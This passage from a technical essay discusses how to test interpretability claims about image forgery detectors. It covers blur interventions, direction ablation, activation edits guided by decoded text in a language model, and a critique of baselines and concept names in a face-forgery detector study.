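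More training doesn't necessarily help. Bazzani and Mossing found that reconstruction kept improving while descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the technique behind a mathematical answer. The mismatch could be worse for a forgery detector, because reconstruction favours whatever varies most in the image feature, such as the subject of the picture, while the detector's score depends on only one direction, w.

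### Changing what the text names

An intervention is the strongest test because it changes the supposed cause. Suppose the decoded text suggests that a detector treats blur as a sign of forgery. Blurring an image should then raise its forgery logit, and sharpening it should lower the logit. To test this, we blur and sharpen both real and forged images in small steps and record the logit at each step.

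Any edit changes more than the quality it is meant to change. For example, blurring an image reduces sharpness but also removes fine generator traces. Including real photographs helps because they have no such traces. A second edit that changes the pixels by a similar amount but leaves sharpness alone, such as a small change in brightness, shows how much the detector's score changes for other reasons. AI editing tools are risky because they often leave autoencoder traces, which could raise the score regardless of what the edit changed.

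The size of the effect matters as well as its direction. If forged images have an average logit of 2 and real ones −2, a blur that raises the logit by 0.1 accounts for little of the difference. If the logit doesn't change, the detector may not use blur, or CLIP's features may not reflect the edit. The blur cue score can help distinguish these cases, since it should rise if the features reflect the blur.

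The other version of the test removes the component of the image feature v along a direction u of length 1. Without rescaling, this changes the logit of a linear detector with weights w by exactly −(u·v)(w·u), so we can calculate the effect without running the detector and compare it with the effect of removing random directions. The result shows whether the detector uses u, but testing whether u stands for blur requires changing the picture. The detector should also stay fixed after the removal. Many experiments that suppress semantic directions retrain it, which tests whether a new detector can work without them.

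Fraser-Taliente and colleagues intervened on a language model by editing the decoded text. While Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the NLA's description suggested the model planned to end with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit-related words with mouse-related ones, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the added difference was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the method worked only about half the time. In another experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description altered the model's choice between odd and even numbers more effectively than adding a random vector.

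These edits test the words and the vector together, because the changed words determine the vector. A cue made from two opposite prompts allows a similar test for a detector on CLIP's shared space. Adding the cue for "blurry" to an image feature should raise the logit if the description is right. But this test assumes CLIP represents blur the same way in images and text, so it can't replace blurring an actual picture.

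### Concept directions in a face-forgery detector

Vanian and colleagues carried out real interventions on a forgery detector, an Xception network trained on FaceForensics++. They worked with the features after its twelfth block, which have a separate vector for each position in the image. Their method learned 16 concepts, each with one direction for detecting it and another for adding it to the features. It then splits the features of an image into two parts:

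X = X_base + Sᵀu

The matrix S contains the 16 directions for adding concepts, and u records how strongly each concept is present. The base is what remains when every concept is at its threshold between present and absent.

The main test combined the base of one image with the concept values u of another and passed the result through the rest of the network. In 87.34% of cases, the verdict matched that of the image that supplied the concept values. Changing the concept values of misclassified images to push them towards the right answer corrected 99.8% of the errors. In a smaller test with 20 images, adding and removing strongly influential concepts moved the scores in the predicted direction on average.

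These results show that the 16 directions affect the detector's output and together carry much of the information behind its verdicts. Tan and colleagues' captions establish far less about UniFD. But the percentages need baselines, because about 78% of the test images were forged. If the pairs were random and the verdicts mostly correct, answering "forged" every time would match nearly 78% of the verdicts. Vanian and colleagues don't report how they balanced the pairs.

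They also don't report the same test with arbitrary directions. The features varied mainly along about 25 dimensions, so copying 16 directions within these might transfer many verdicts even if the directions didn't represent meaningful concepts. The 99.8% figure is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers knew the right answer and chose edits to produce it. A large enough push along any influential direction can change a verdict, whether or not that direction caused the original error.

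The names are a separate matter. Vanian and colleagues assigned them by hand, using the five image patches where each concept was strongest, its effect on the score and its overlap with parts of the face. The overlap measure is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. These are three of the names:

| Name | Best overlap with a part of the face | Real test images where present (%) | Forged test images where present |
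|---|---|---|---|
| "fake-neck" | 0.22 (neck) | 96.8 | 98–99% for all four forgery methods |
| "fake-eyes" | 0.03 (skin and eyebrows) | 8.7 | 11–70%, depending on the method |
| "fake-nose" | 0.15 (nose) | 1.1 | 3–91%, depending on the method |

Coarse maps overlap poorly with small features such as eyes, so the low values don't prove that the names are wrong. But "fake-neck" is a misleading name for something present in almost every real image, even if a stronger response pushes the score towards "forged". The concept called "fake-nose" was common in images from DeepFakes and FaceSwap and rare in those from the other two methods. It could be a trace of the first two methods that happens to be strongest near the nose.

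The interventions can't distinguish between these readings because their results don't depend on the names. Swapping the labels "fake-nose" and "fake-eyes" would leave the results at 87.34% and 99.8%. To test "fake-nose", one could copy just the nose from a DeepFakes image into the matching real frame and, separately, copy everything except the nose. If the concept's value and the score change when the nose is copied but not when the rest is, the name gives the right location. To find out what about the nose matters, one would then have to change its sharpness, colour and compression separately.
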